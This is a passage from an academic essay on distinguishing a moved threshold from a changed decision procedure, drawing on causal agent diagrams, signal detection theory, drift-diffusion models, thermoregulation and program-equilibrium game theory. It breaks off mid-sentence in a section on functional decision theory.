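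Leaving out the dial has a similar effect when the owner turns it down because gas has become expensive. The model then has an arrow from the price of gas to the heater's mechanism. Including the dial as a variable moves the arrow to the dial's mechanism, which is the owner's way of setting it. Turning the dial up because of a draught changes its setting $s$ but not its mechanism $\tilde s$, whereas deciding to live in a warmer house changes $\tilde s$. The heater's mechanism stays the same in both cases.

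If somebody turns the dial often, the shorter model may not show a threshold. Suppose the dial is at 22 on three days in ten and at 20 on the rest, regardless of the temperature. In a room at 21 degrees, the heater runs with probability 0.3. An investigator who doesn't know about the dial would describe the thermostat as behaving randomly between 20 and 22 degrees.

Even with the dial on the list, we have to check that turning it doesn't change $\tilde h$. One way is to turn it to 22 and back to 20, then see whether the heater does what it did before at each temperature. If the dial only changes $s$, the heater should always do the same thing at a given temperature and setting. If turning the dial has bent a spring, the heater may now come on at 20.5 degrees with the dial at 20, which it never did before. In that case, turning the dial changed both the setting and the mechanism.

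Another check is how soon the heater responds. Some thermostats might read the dial only at midnight and store the number until the next midnight. If somebody turns the dial from 20 to 22 at eight in the evening, a room at 21 degrees gets no heat until after midnight. The dial's position at eight doesn't affect what the heater does at nine, so a causal model shouldn't have an arrow from one to the other. It should include the stored number, with the dial's position at the previous midnight as its cause. Somebody who drew the arrow from the dial would find the mistake by turning the dial and waiting an hour.

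Kenton and colleagues advise including only variables that we know how to measure and set, and whose mechanisms we also know how to measure and set. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another. A dial meets the first condition because anyone can read it and turn it, but a bank clerk's strictness doesn't if her refusals are the only sign of it. The second condition excludes a model that lists the dial setting in Celsius and in Fahrenheit as two variables, since setting the Celsius variable to 20 rules out every Fahrenheit value except 68.

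Leaving the dial out of a model is also different from removing it from the thermostat. Mishra and colleagues show that every intervention in a causal game is a combination of four basic kinds: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism, adding an object-level variable and removing one. A technician who takes the dial off a thermostat and solders the threshold at 20 has removed a variable, so the heater no longer depends on anything its owner can turn. If a modeller only leaves the dial out of the description, the owner can still turn it. Either could explain why a model has no dial, so it is worth checking which one happened.

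We could make the same choice about the mouse in the paper's example, which knows the odds but can't see the cheese. Suppose we let it see all three squares before it moves, and add the cheese's location to the list as something it sees. Its best rule is now "go towards the cheese", which succeeds with probability 0.75 at any value of $q$. When $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse goes right on 10 per cent of trials instead of 90 per cent, but its decision rule stays the same. Changing $q$ used to change the mouse's rule and now changes only what it sees, just as adding a dial to the list turns a new rule into a new setting. Unlike adding the dial, though, letting the mouse see the cheese changes its actual situation.

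### Repeated episodes

Kenton and colleagues use repetition to make the difference between the two kinds of variable more concrete. Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse on the ice repeatedly, and the mouse can learn only from earlier runs, or *episodes*. If the experimenter changes the odds in every episode, the mouse has time to discover the change and adapt, so this is an intervention on a mechanism. If she moves the cheese in a single episode, after the mouse has settled on a rule, the mouse can't adapt, so this is an intervention on an object-level variable. To find out what a mechanism is, she records many episodes after the mouse has stopped learning, though strictly she would need infinitely many.

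Appendix B of the paper derives a mechanised diagram from a two-round game. A gambler chooses between two slot machines, sees what she wins, and chooses again. The first diagram shows her choice and her winnings in each round, with a mechanism for each. Her second-round rule depends on what she chose and won in the first round. The appendix then removes the first round's choice and winnings from the diagram but keeps their influence, so the first-round odds, which affected her second-round rule through her winnings, now have an arrow directly to it. Finally, it merges the two rounds' odds into one variable and her two rules into another. Observing the merged rule means observing her second-round rule, and intervening on either merged variable means setting it in both rounds.

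For example, suppose that the left machine always pays, the right one never does, and the gambler starts on the left. She stays with a machine that has paid and leaves one that hasn't. If the machines are secretly swapped before the first round, she loses on the left, moves to the right and wins. If they are swapped between the rounds, she wins on the left, stays there and loses. Only the earlier swap, which affects both rounds, changes her second choice.

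A thermostat's dial is harder to place. Take an owner who sets the dial once a year, in October, and a neighbour whose clock turns his dial to 20 every morning and to 17 at ten every night. If we count a value as part of a mechanism when it stays the same from one episode to the next, the verdict depends on how long an episode is:

| Length of an episode | Dial set once a year | Dial on a nightly schedule |
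|---|---|---|
| One minute | part of a mechanism, since it keeps one value for about 525,600 episodes | an object-level variable, since it changes between episodes |
| One day | part of a mechanism, since it keeps one value for about 365 episodes | the setting is an object-level variable, and the timetable behind it is a mechanism |
| One year | an object-level variable, since each episode can have a different value | the same as for one day |

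Even these verdicts assume we watch for long enough. If each episode lasts one minute, someone who records the neighbour's heater from midnight to one o'clock sees sixty episodes with the dial at 17 and has no reason to call the setting a variable.

When we lengthen the episode from a day to a year, the owner's dial changes from a mechanism to a variable, even though her thermostat hasn't changed. How often a value changes was already the least reliable practical criterion, and repetition doesn't make it more reliable.

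Repetition works for the mouse and the gambler because they learn. They adopt a different rule if the change occurs in every episode but not if it occurs in only one, so the experimenter can tell the two interventions apart by their effects. A relay doesn't learn, so with the dial at 22, the heater runs in a room at 21 degrees whether the dial has been there for an hour or all winter. The length of the change matters once we include the owner, because one night at 22 makes little difference to her gas bill, but a whole winter may lead her to turn the dial down next October. Repeated episodes can therefore help us find out what affects how she sets the dial, but they don't settle whether the relay has a new rule or a new input.

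### Does a physical system come with this division?

The researcher Ryan Carey raised a more general version of this problem in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' Alignment Forum summary of their paper. He agreed that their approach works well once somebody has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. For a physical system, though, he said we would first have to know what counts as a policy and which of its causes count as representing the agent's influence on the world. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He wrote that such questions "don't seem to have objectively right or wrong answers". He thought the paper brought some conceptual clarity, but did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it in practice.

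Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, accepted that the approach depends on a division of the variables and said the paper should have given more prominence to Appendix B, which derives a natural division from the object-level variables of a repeated game. On Carey's example of the reflex, he replied that evolution would have produced other reflexes in another environment. He therefore attributed the decision behind a reflex to evolution, much as the decisions behind a thermostat belong to its designers.

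His reply works for the gambler, because nobody doubts that her choices and winnings are object-level variables. Repeating the game then shows that a rule also connects one round with the next. But the construction starts from a list of object-level variables, and people disagree about what belongs on that list for the thermostat. Someone who thinks the dial is part of the heater's mechanism will leave it off, and repeating the game won't add it.

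Critics also object that a reflective agent can change its policy in the middle of an episode. Suppose an episode is one working day, and halfway through the morning a bank clerk discovers that a borrower she approved lied to her. She immediately raises the required score from 600 to 650 and turns away the next applicant. An event during the episode has changed her rule for the rest of it. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows from mechanisms to object-level variables, but their procedure for drawing the diagram reports an error if it finds an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism.

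There are two ways to fit the clerk into their model. We can make each applicant a separate episode, so that the discovery comes between episodes and her new rule applies from the next one. Or we can keep the day as the episode and add the discovery as an object-level variable, in which case she has followed one rule all day, "require 600, or 650 after catching a liar". Only the first model contains a change of rule. It seems closer to what happened if she had never thought about liars before that morning, while the second seems closer if the bank's manual had always told her to raise the minimum after a fraud. We choose between them by looking at how she came to raise the minimum, which neither diagram includes.

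Kenton and colleagues say that whether a variable is classified as a decision, a goal or something else depends on which other variables are in the model, and they describe a choice of variables as "a frame in which to model the system". The thermostat's dial suggests that the division into variables and mechanisms also depends on this choice, since whether the heater's mechanism changes depends on which other variables the model includes.

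Some divisions may still be better than others. Before *Discovering Agents*, Everitt and Langlois drew a diagram of a learning program whose decisions a human can override. They drew the program's policy as an ordinary variable, with an arrow from the override to the policy. A reader could take this to mean that the program sees whether the human has overridden it before it acts. *Discovering Agents* instead draws the policy as a mechanism, with the arrow coming from the override's mechanism. In this version, the program can learn a policy that allows for how overriding usually works, but it doesn't see the override when it chooses an action. The two diagrams lead to different predictions about a single surprise override, so one could test them.

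Everitt's other reply to his critics was that the main value of the work is conceptual, even though the paper presents a procedure for discovering agents from experiments. He considers it almost irrelevant whether anyone has a practical algorithm for finding causal diagrams, because the aim is to clarify how ideas such as influence, incentive and agency relate. That is useful in an argument about a thermostat. If one person's diagram includes the dial and the other's doesn't, they can agree about everything the heater will do and still disagree about whether its mechanism changed. If both diagrams include the dial, but the two people disagree about whether the heater reads it continuously or only at midnight, they can find out by turning the dial at eight o'clock.

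## Telling a moved threshold from changed evidence in behaviour

An investigator can test a thermostat by turning its dial, but can't directly adjust a radiologist's threshold for reporting a tumour. Often the only evidence about that threshold is a record of the scans the radiologist saw and what she reported. If she starts reporting more tumours, her threshold may have fallen, so that she now accepts fainter shadows. Or her threshold may be the same but her evidence has changed, because a new screen makes every shadow look darker.

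### Hits and false alarms

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, describes such judgements with two ingredients. Each scan gives the radiologist some amount of evidence, which varies from scan to scan even when there is no tumour. She reports a tumour when the evidence exceeds a *criterion*, the theory's name for a threshold. Suppose that the evidence from healthy scans follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the evidence from scans with tumours has mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. Her *hit rate* $H$ is the proportion of tumours she reports, and her *false-alarm rate* $F$ is the proportion of healthy scans on which she reports one. If $k$ is her criterion and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution,

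$$H=\Phi(1.5-k),\qquad F=\Phi(-k)$$

Psychologists summarise the two rates with two further numbers. If $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$,

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

The first, $d'$, is the distance between the two distributions, which shows how well she can tell the scans apart. The second, $c$, is the position of her criterion relative to the midpoint between the distributions.

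| | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion at 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Criterion lowered to 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Criterion at 0.75, with 0.5 added to every observation | 0.89 | 0.40 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Criterion at 0.75, with 0.5 added only when there is a tumour | 0.89 | 0.23 | 2.0 | −0.25 |

The second and third rows are identical. A radiologist will report tumours at the same rates whether she has become less strict or her new screen darkens every scan by the same amount, just as a heater runs at the same times whether its set-point is raised or its sensor reads low. The record does show that she did not simply become better at telling tumours from healthy tissue, because $d'$ would then have risen.

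Psychologists meet the same problem when they study conscious experience. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* describes a person in a dark room who presses a button whenever he sees a faint light. The experimenter then imposes a large fine for each light he misses, and both his hits and his false alarms go up. The question is whether he now sees the light more often or only presses the button more often. About two in three of the consciousness researchers who answered it did not think he would see the light more often. That seems the natural answer because we know about the fine, which gives him a reason to press. The hit and false-alarm rates alone would fit either answer.

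### A visual illusion that looks like a changed criterion

Witt, Taylor and colleagues show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* why it is a mistake to treat $c$ as a measure of decision-making and $d'$ as a measure of perception, as many psychologists have. They use the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. Nearly everyone accepts that the illusion affects how the line looks, so if $d'$ measured perception, the illusion should change it.

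Their ten simulated observers each judged 1,000 lines, either 5 or 7 centimetres long. Perceived length had a standard deviation of 1.2 centimetres and was shifted 13 per cent by the tails. Observers always answered "long" if the line seemed longer than 6 centimetres. The tails changed $c$ but not $d'$, even though the criterion never moved. When the researchers simulated a moving criterion instead, they got similar values.

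In their diagrams, the tails shift both lines by 0.8 centimetres, which is about 13 per cent of the 6-centimetre midpoint. With outward tails, the observer calls 93 per cent of the long lines and 43 per cent of the short ones "long". Lowering the criterion to 5.2 centimetres instead gives the same percentages, but only because the tails shift both lines equally. If the tails stretched each line by 13 per cent of its own length, the means would be 5.65 and 7.91 centimetres, and $d'$ would rise from 1.67 to 1.88.

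The usual reading can even lead to two different conclusions about the same illusion. When a single flash of light comes with two beeps, people often see two flashes. Some researchers compared trials with two beeps to silent trials, found a lower $d'$, and concluded that the beeps affect perception. Witt and colleagues used the published accuracy scores to compare two beeps with one beep. The values of $d'$ were close, at about 0.73 and 0.83, but $c$ was 2.08 with two beeps and −1.24 with one. By the same reasoning, this comparison would attribute the illusion to decision.

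Witt and colleagues allow an exception for experiments in which the signal is sometimes truly absent and the manipulation can affect only the evidence from the signal. The last row of the radiologist's table is such a case. Her false-alarm rate stays at 0.23 because nothing has changed on healthy scans. They say that $c$ reflects only the decision in these experiments, which is slightly too strong. In the table $c$ falls to −0.25 although the criterion stays at 0.75, because $c$ is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, and shifting one of them moves that midpoint. The false-alarm rate is a safer guide, provided we know that the manipulation doesn't affect the no-signal trials. A screen that darkens every scan doesn't meet that condition, because it changes the healthy scans too.

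### Moving a criterion on purpose

Perhaps a moved criterion can be detected in behaviour. If an unnatural criterion is hard to hold steady, it will vary from trial to trial and make the observer's judgements less precise. Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues (2011), in *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity*, tested this on three people, two of them authors of the paper. Each saw a row of three fuzzy patches for a fifth of a second and judged whether the middle one was above or below the line through the other two. In later sessions they pressed one chosen button whenever they were unsure.

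A *psychometric function* shows how often a person answers "up" at each displacement of the patch. The researchers measured its midpoint, where the person answers "up" half the time, and its spread, which is larger when the person is less precise. One observer's midpoint moved from −0.57 to 1.00, measured as a percentage of the distance between patches, while his spread rose only from 2.11 to 2.29. The other two observers' midpoints moved by about 0.6 each. No observer's spread changed significantly. In a second experiment, the observers learned an arbitrary criterion from feedback on whether each answer was "right", and four of five comparisons again showed no significant loss of precision.

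Three observers are enough to show that a person can move her criterion without an obvious loss of precision to reveal it. Morgan and colleagues don't claim that a deliberate bias never reduces precision, and their sample would be too small to establish that.

The instruction to press "up" when unsure also sounds like a new procedure, since it adds a step. The observer first checks whether the evidence is clear and only then looks at its direction. Write $e$ for the evidence, positive for "up", and $m$ for the margin within which she feels unsure. She presses "up" if $e$ is between $-m$ and $m$, and otherwise follows the sign of $e$. But this means that she presses "up" exactly when

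$$e>-m$$

which is the ordinary rule with its criterion moved from 0 to $-m$. If the same procedure only requires the same outputs, she is following the ordinary rule with a new criterion. If it requires the same steps, she may not be, and her button presses don't show which steps she took.

Morgan and colleagues use their result to question some reported perceptual effects. In one experiment, people who had only imagined motion in one direction tended to see a random display as moving in the other. The shift was less than 30 per cent of the spread, small enough that a response bias could have produced it. The experimenters had tried to rule out bias by adding a delay, because a real aftereffect should fade. Morgan and colleagues reply that participants might expect the effect to fade and answer accordingly. They suggest using an effect that participants have never heard of.

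*Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* argues that a single psychometric curve can't separate a perceptual bias from a decision bias, because either could shift it. An experiment can separate them if we know something about how perception differs between conditions. Suppose one stimulus biases perception to the right by an unknown amount $P$, its mirror image biases it to the left by the same amount, and the decision bias $D$ is the same for both. The curves then shift by $D+P$ and $D-P$. The average of the two shifts is $D$, and half their difference is $P$. If the shifts are 5 and 1, for example, the decision bias is 3 and the perceptual bias is 2. This works only if the mirror images have equal and opposite effects on perception and the decision bias is the same for both.

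### What response times add

A record that includes how long each decision took can separate more explanations. In the *drift-diffusion model*, evidence doesn't arrive all at once. It starts at zero and accumulates until it reaches a bound at $a$, for one answer, or at $-a$, for the other. *Semantic influences on object detection* gives the usual equation, in which the evidence $y$ changes over a short time $dt$ by

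$$dy=v\,dt+dn$$

The *drift* $v$ is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct answer, and $dn$ is random noise with variance $s^2dt$. A radiologist with clearer scans has a higher drift, and a more cautious one has a higher bound.

If $P$ is the probability of reaching the correct bound first and $T$ is the average time this takes, then

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2va/s^2}},\qquad T=\frac{a(2P-1)}{v}$$

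The second formula follows from where the evidence ends on average. It ends at $a$ with probability $P$ and at $-a$ otherwise, so its average endpoint is $a(2P-1)$. The evidence moves by $v$ per unit of time on average, so dividing the average endpoint by $v$ gives the average time.

| Drift | Bound | Noise | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
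| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Halving either the bound or the drift lowers accuracy to 0.73, so you can't tell from the error rate alone which one changed. But halving the bound cuts decision time to less than a third, while halving the drift lengthens it. Similarly, a radiologist who makes more mistakes because she has become hasty will speed up, while one whose scans have become blurred will slow down.

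The measured response time also includes the time she needs to take in the scan and press a key. Researchers estimate this *non-decision time* separately, because otherwise a slow key press could be mistaken for caution.

*Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* uses this kind of model to break down a shift that a psychometric function alone could not explain. Looking at a happy or sad face for a while changes how people classify the next one. Most of the shift came from a change in drift, which the researchers attribute to how people represented the faces, but a change in the bounds also contributed. The bounds contributed less in the second experiment, where the researchers chose faces for each participant that balanced the two responses, so the split between perception and decision depended partly on which faces people saw.

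### Two limits of the drift-diffusion model

If we multiply the drift, the bound and the noise by the same number, nothing observable changes. Doubling all three makes the evidence move twice as far at every moment, but the bound is also twice as far away, so the evidence reaches it at the same time. In the formulas, both $va/s^2$ and $a/v$ stay the same. Researchers therefore usually fix the noise at 1.

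Fixing the noise at 1 is harmless within a single condition, because it only sets the units. Fixing it at 1 in two conditions assumes that the noise is the same in both. Take the hasty radiologist, with drift 1, bound 0.5 and noise 1. Doubling all three gives drift 2, bound 1 and noise 2, which predicts the same choices and response times. Her original values were all 1, so under this second description her bound never moved, and the evidence and the noise both became twice as strong. An analyst who fixes the noise at 1 will report a lower bound whichever description is true.

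These ambiguities affect real analyses. When *An Overcomplete Approach to Fitting Drift-Diffusion Decision Models to Trial-By-Trial Data* compared methods on simulated data, every method partly confounded noise with the height of the bound. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* reports a reanalysis of a timing experiment using a related accumulation model. The sign of the correlation between one of the model's parameters and people's performance on another task depended on which quantity the analysts fixed. *dynConfiR*, a paper on software for fitting such models, points out that an experimental manipulation that affects only one parameter may make the others identifiable. Researchers still have to justify the assumption that the manipulation affects only that parameter.

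The other limit concerns bounds that fall during a decision. A person who faces a deadline may need less and less evidence as it approaches. She may instead have a growing *urgency signal* $u(t)$ that adds the same amount to the support for both answers, while the bound stays at $a$. She then answers "right" when $y+u(t)\geq a$ and "left" when $-y+u(t)\geq a$, so she decides as soon as

$$|y|\geq a-u(t)$$

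Lowering a decision threshold by an urgency signal $u(t)$ produces the same decisions as keeping the threshold fixed and adding $u(t)$ to the evidence. If the threshold starts at 1 and urgency grows by 0.2 per second, evidence of 0.6 is enough after two seconds. We can say that the threshold has dropped to 0.6 or that urgency has added 0.4 to the evidence. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of random stimuli account for trial-to-trial variability* also treats the two as theoretically equivalent.

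In other models urgency multiplies the evidence. *Of monkeys and men* compares such a model with fixed and falling bounds. Multiplying the accumulated evidence by $g(t)$ has the same effect as lowering the bound to $a/g(t)$, so multiplication alone doesn't make the models' behaviour differ. But the full urgency-gating model, as *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* describes it, also loses old evidence within a fraction of a second. Experimenters can test for this loss by giving a strong hint at the start of a trial. The hint should have little effect on a late decision under urgency gating, whereas an ordinary accumulator with a falling bound would still count it.

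Researchers can also measure brain activity. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* describes recordings from neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex during judgements about motion. Part of the neurons' activity grew for both answers regardless of the evidence, and it grew faster when the monkey was under pressure to respond quickly. Just before each response, the activity reached about the same level. For these neurons at least, a rising signal with a fixed bound describes the activity better than a falling bound does, although the two accounts predict the same behaviour.

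A falling bound doesn't necessarily mean that the decision procedure is changing. If the bound falls on the same schedule in every trial, elapsed time can be an input to a single rule. Hard decisions take longer, so they tend to end when the bound is lower. An analyst who assumes a constant bound might wrongly conclude that people lower their thresholds for hard choices. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* warns about errors of this general kind.

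### Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus

Researchers can also intervene on whatever adjusts the bound. Cavanagh, Wiecki and colleagues (2011), in *Subthalamic nucleus stimulation reverses mediofrontal influence over decision threshold*, studied people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small, deep brain structure that seems to restrain impulsive actions. Participants learned how often various symbols paid off and then chose between pairs of them. Choices between symbols of similar value produce more conflict, and people usually make them more slowly.

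The researchers recorded electrical activity over the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and fitted a drift-diffusion model. With stimulation off, stronger activity at 4 to 8 hertz was associated with a higher decision threshold on high-conflict trials. With stimulation on, stronger activity was associated with a lower threshold, and patients made more impulsive choices. Recordings near the subthalamic nucleus also showed more activity at 2.5 to 5 hertz during high-conflict decisions.

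A simplified version with invented numbers shows what reversed. Let $\theta$ be the prefrontal activity on a difficult trial, measured from its average, and suppose that

$$a=1+0.2\,\theta\ \text{ without stimulation},\qquad a=1-0.2\,\theta\ \text{ with it}$$

When $\theta=1$, the bound is 1.2 without stimulation and 0.8 with it. If drift and noise are both 1, stimulation lowers accuracy from 0.92 to 0.83 and mean decision time from 1.00 to 0.53. When $\theta=0$, the bound is 1 with or without stimulation. So stimulation acts more like a change in how the agent sets its bound in response to $\theta$ than like a direct reduction of the bound.

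If its assumptions about noise and the shape of the bound hold, the fitted model identifies a change in one parameter, the link between prefrontal activity and the bound. It doesn't show whether that link is part of the patient's decision procedure. Someone who defines her procedure as "gather evidence until it reaches the bound" can say that it stayed the same and received different bounds. Someone who thinks that slowing down for hard choices is part of how she decides will say that the stimulation changed her procedure, which may affect how responsible she is for a hasty choice. Better estimates of the parameter wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the estimates.

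Later experiments support the link between the subthalamic nucleus and the bound but complicate it. Herz, Zavala and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Correlates of Decision Thresholds in the Human Subthalamic Nucleus*, found that slow activity in the nucleus predicted trial-to-trial changes in the bound, and that this relationship depended on how cautious people were being. In *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation*, patients received stimulation at different moments while judging what they saw. Stimulation reduced the usual slowing on difficult trials only if it came within a short window during deliberation.

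Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease*, tested whether the nucleus also controls the fall of the bound within a trial, and found that stimulation had no effect on it in a task without conflict, time pressure or reward. This is compatible with the effect Cavanagh and colleagues found in difficult choices, but it is evidence against the idea that the nucleus controls the bound in every kind of decision. Branam, Gold and Ding (2024), in *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys*, stimulated healthy monkeys, whose decisions didn't reflect Parkinson's disease. They found effects on the accumulation of evidence as well as on the bounds. Stimulation can therefore change both the threshold and the evidence, and an analyst who allowed only the bound to vary would miss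 the change in the evidence.

### Shivering and sweating at the same temperature

Sometimes a single response is enough to tell a moved set-point from a changed measurement. Suppose two people each have a body temperature of 38.5 degrees. One has an infection and is shivering under a blanket, while the other has just run a race and is sweating. *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* sets out the traditional account, in which a thermostat in the hypothalamus compares body temperature with a set-point. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* describes fever as an upward shift in that set-point. If the infection has raised the first person's set-point to 39.5, she is a degree too cold, whereas the runner, whose set-point is still 37, is a degree and a half too hot.

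We can tell from the body's response whether its set-point or its temperature has been raised. Raising the set-point makes the body act as if it were cold, while raising its temperature makes it act as if it were hot. The radiologist's case was harder because a lower criterion and a darker screen both made her report more tumours.

We still need to know something about the patient's history. When her fever breaks, her set-point may return to 37 while her body is still at 38.5, and she will sweat just as the runner does. Shivering at 38.5 doesn't prove that her set-point has risen either, because she would also shiver if her set-point were 37 and her hypothalamus registered her temperature as 36.

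*Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* quotes a more basic objection, which the physiologist Andrej Romanovsky raised in 2007. He argued that body temperature depends on "independent thermoeffector loops, each having its own afferent and efferent branches". On his account, sweating, shivering and the widening of blood vessels each have their own incoming signals and outgoing commands. Nothing has to combine the signals into one body temperature or compare it with one set-point. The loops coordinate because each changes the temperature that the others respond to.

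Suppose a house has a heater that runs below 19 degrees and a separate device that opens a window above 23. The room will usually stay between the two, and somebody who recorded its temperature for a year might report a set-point of 21, although neither device contains that number. Following Romanovsky, *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* uses "set point" for each response's own threshold, such as the body temperature at which sweating begins, and "balance point" for the temperature that results from all the responses together.

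On this view, fever can still make a person shiver at 38.5 degrees by raising the temperature below which shivering starts, but it needn't raise the sweating threshold by the same amount. If an infection moved the shivering threshold to 39 and left the sweating threshold at 37.5, both responses could be active at 38.5, which a controller with a single set-point would never produce. A doctor who says the set-point has gone up may predict the shivering correctly, but there is then no single answer to whether the set-point changed, and she has to ask about each response separately.

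## Comparing players whose thresholds differ

Players in a game have to predict each other, and some ways of doing so rely on both players having the same decision procedure. If two players differ only in a threshold, whether they cooperate may depend on whether that counts as a difference in procedure.

The standard example is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, cooperating gives the other player 3, and defecting gives the defector 1:

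| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 4 for the other player |
| **You defect** | 4 for you, 0 for the other player | 1 each |

Whatever the other player does, you get 1 more by defecting. But if both players act on this reasoning, they each get 1 when they could each have had 3.

### Programs that read each other's text

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program to choose for her. Because programs are text, each can compare the other's text with its own before it acts. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in a paper of the same title, described the simplest cooperative program: "If his program is the same as mine, then I cooperate, otherwise I defect". Two players who submit this program get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's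 program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing her program alone, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*.

Suppose each program also has a backup rule for days when the other's text is unavailable. Under this rule, the program estimates the probability that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if the estimate meets a threshold. The first player's threshold is 0.6 and the second's is 0.8, but their programs are otherwise identical. Today both texts are available, so neither program will use its backup rule. But because the texts differ by one character, both programs defect and the players get 1 each.

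If the players move their thresholds to a separate data file and the programs compare only their program text, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. Moving a thermostat's set-point from its program to its memory didn't change when the heater ran, but here the same move raises each player's payoff by 2.

Leaving the threshold out of the comparison is safe only because the programs ignore it when their texts match. Suppose they instead cooperate if the texts match *and* their estimate reaches the threshold in the data file. A player can then set her threshold to 2, which no probability can reach. Her text still matches, so the other program may cooperate while hers defects, and she gets 4. In the extreme case, the program text is just an instruction to run whatever is in the data file. All such programs match, so a player learns nothing from the match about what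 the other will do. A player should check whether the other could exploit her through the threshold before leaving it out of the comparison.

Later programs can cooperate without having matching text. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Each simulation copies the one inside it, so both programs end up cooperating. This works even if one program uses $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the other uses 0.1. A player whose program always defects gets $1+3\times 0.05=1.15$ on average against the program with $\varepsilon=0.05$, which is less than she would have got by cooperating.

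*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends the approach to a wider range of equilibria and shows that simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can unless the programs share a source of random numbers. Another family of programs looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate. For all these programs, a difference between 0.6 and 0.8 matters only if it affects what the other program does in this game.

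### Cooperation based on measured similarity

Players often can't read each other's programs but have some idea of how similar they are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, let each player observe a single number, a noisy measure of the difference between their policies. In their simplest example, a policy consists of a threshold $t$, and a player cooperates if the difference she observes is at most $t$. A higher threshold therefore makes a player more cooperative here. The observed difference is

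$$|t_1-t_2|+Z$$

where $Z$ is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player, with all values equally likely.

Two players have thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, and each observes 0.2 plus noise. The first cooperates if her noise is at most 0.4, and the second if his is at most 0.6.

| Thresholds | Probability of cooperating | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 2.2 and 2.2 |
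| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 2.4 and 1.6 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 2.6 and 2.6 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |

Each player does best to match the other. If both thresholds are 0.8 and she lowers hers to 0.6, she gets 2.4 instead of 2.6. Her probability of cooperating falls by 0.4, half because her threshold is lower and half because she observes a larger difference, and this gains her 0.4. But he observes the larger difference too, so his probability of cooperating falls by 0.2, which costs her 0.6. Any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium, while 0.6 against 0.8 is not. (There are also equilibria in which both thresholds are 0 or lower and nobody ever cooperates.)

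This cooperation depends on counting the threshold as part of the policy, though treating all settings as one rule works well in a thermostat's manual. The policies here differ only in their thresholds, so a measure that ignored thresholds would rate every pair as identical. A player could then lower her threshold without losing the other's cooperation, and both would defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a measure that gives every pair the same value leaves only the equilibria of the original game.

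They also prove that the right measure can support any outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure against a hostile opponent. The outcome can therefore depend on which measure someone chooses. In experiments with neural networks, they measured how differently two networks acted across a sample of situations. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs. Networks without that training generally ended up defecting.

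*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) instead gives players a similarity score from 0 to 1. At 0, the equilibria are ordinary Nash equilibria. In some games, a score above one half or two thirds makes full cooperation the only equilibrium of the kind the paper studies. Two LLM agents would be exact copies only if they had the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. If one prompt set a confidence threshold of 0.6 and the other set 0.8, the agents wouldn't be exact copies, but they might still be similar enough to cooperate.

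### Functional decision theory

In all these games, a player has a reason to cooperate because the other program or policy responds to hers. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that she can have such a reason even when neither player observes anything about the other. Two working calculators both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a player should likewise treat her choice as the output of a mathematical function that other systems may also compute, and ask which output would have the best results.

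Their first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin who reasons in exactly the same way. A causal decision theorist considers only what her own act would cause. She can't affect her twin, so she defects. A functional decision theorist considers what would happen if the reasoning they share ended in "cooperate" or in "defect". With the payoffs above, she would get 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, so she cooperates.

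In symbols, she chooses the action

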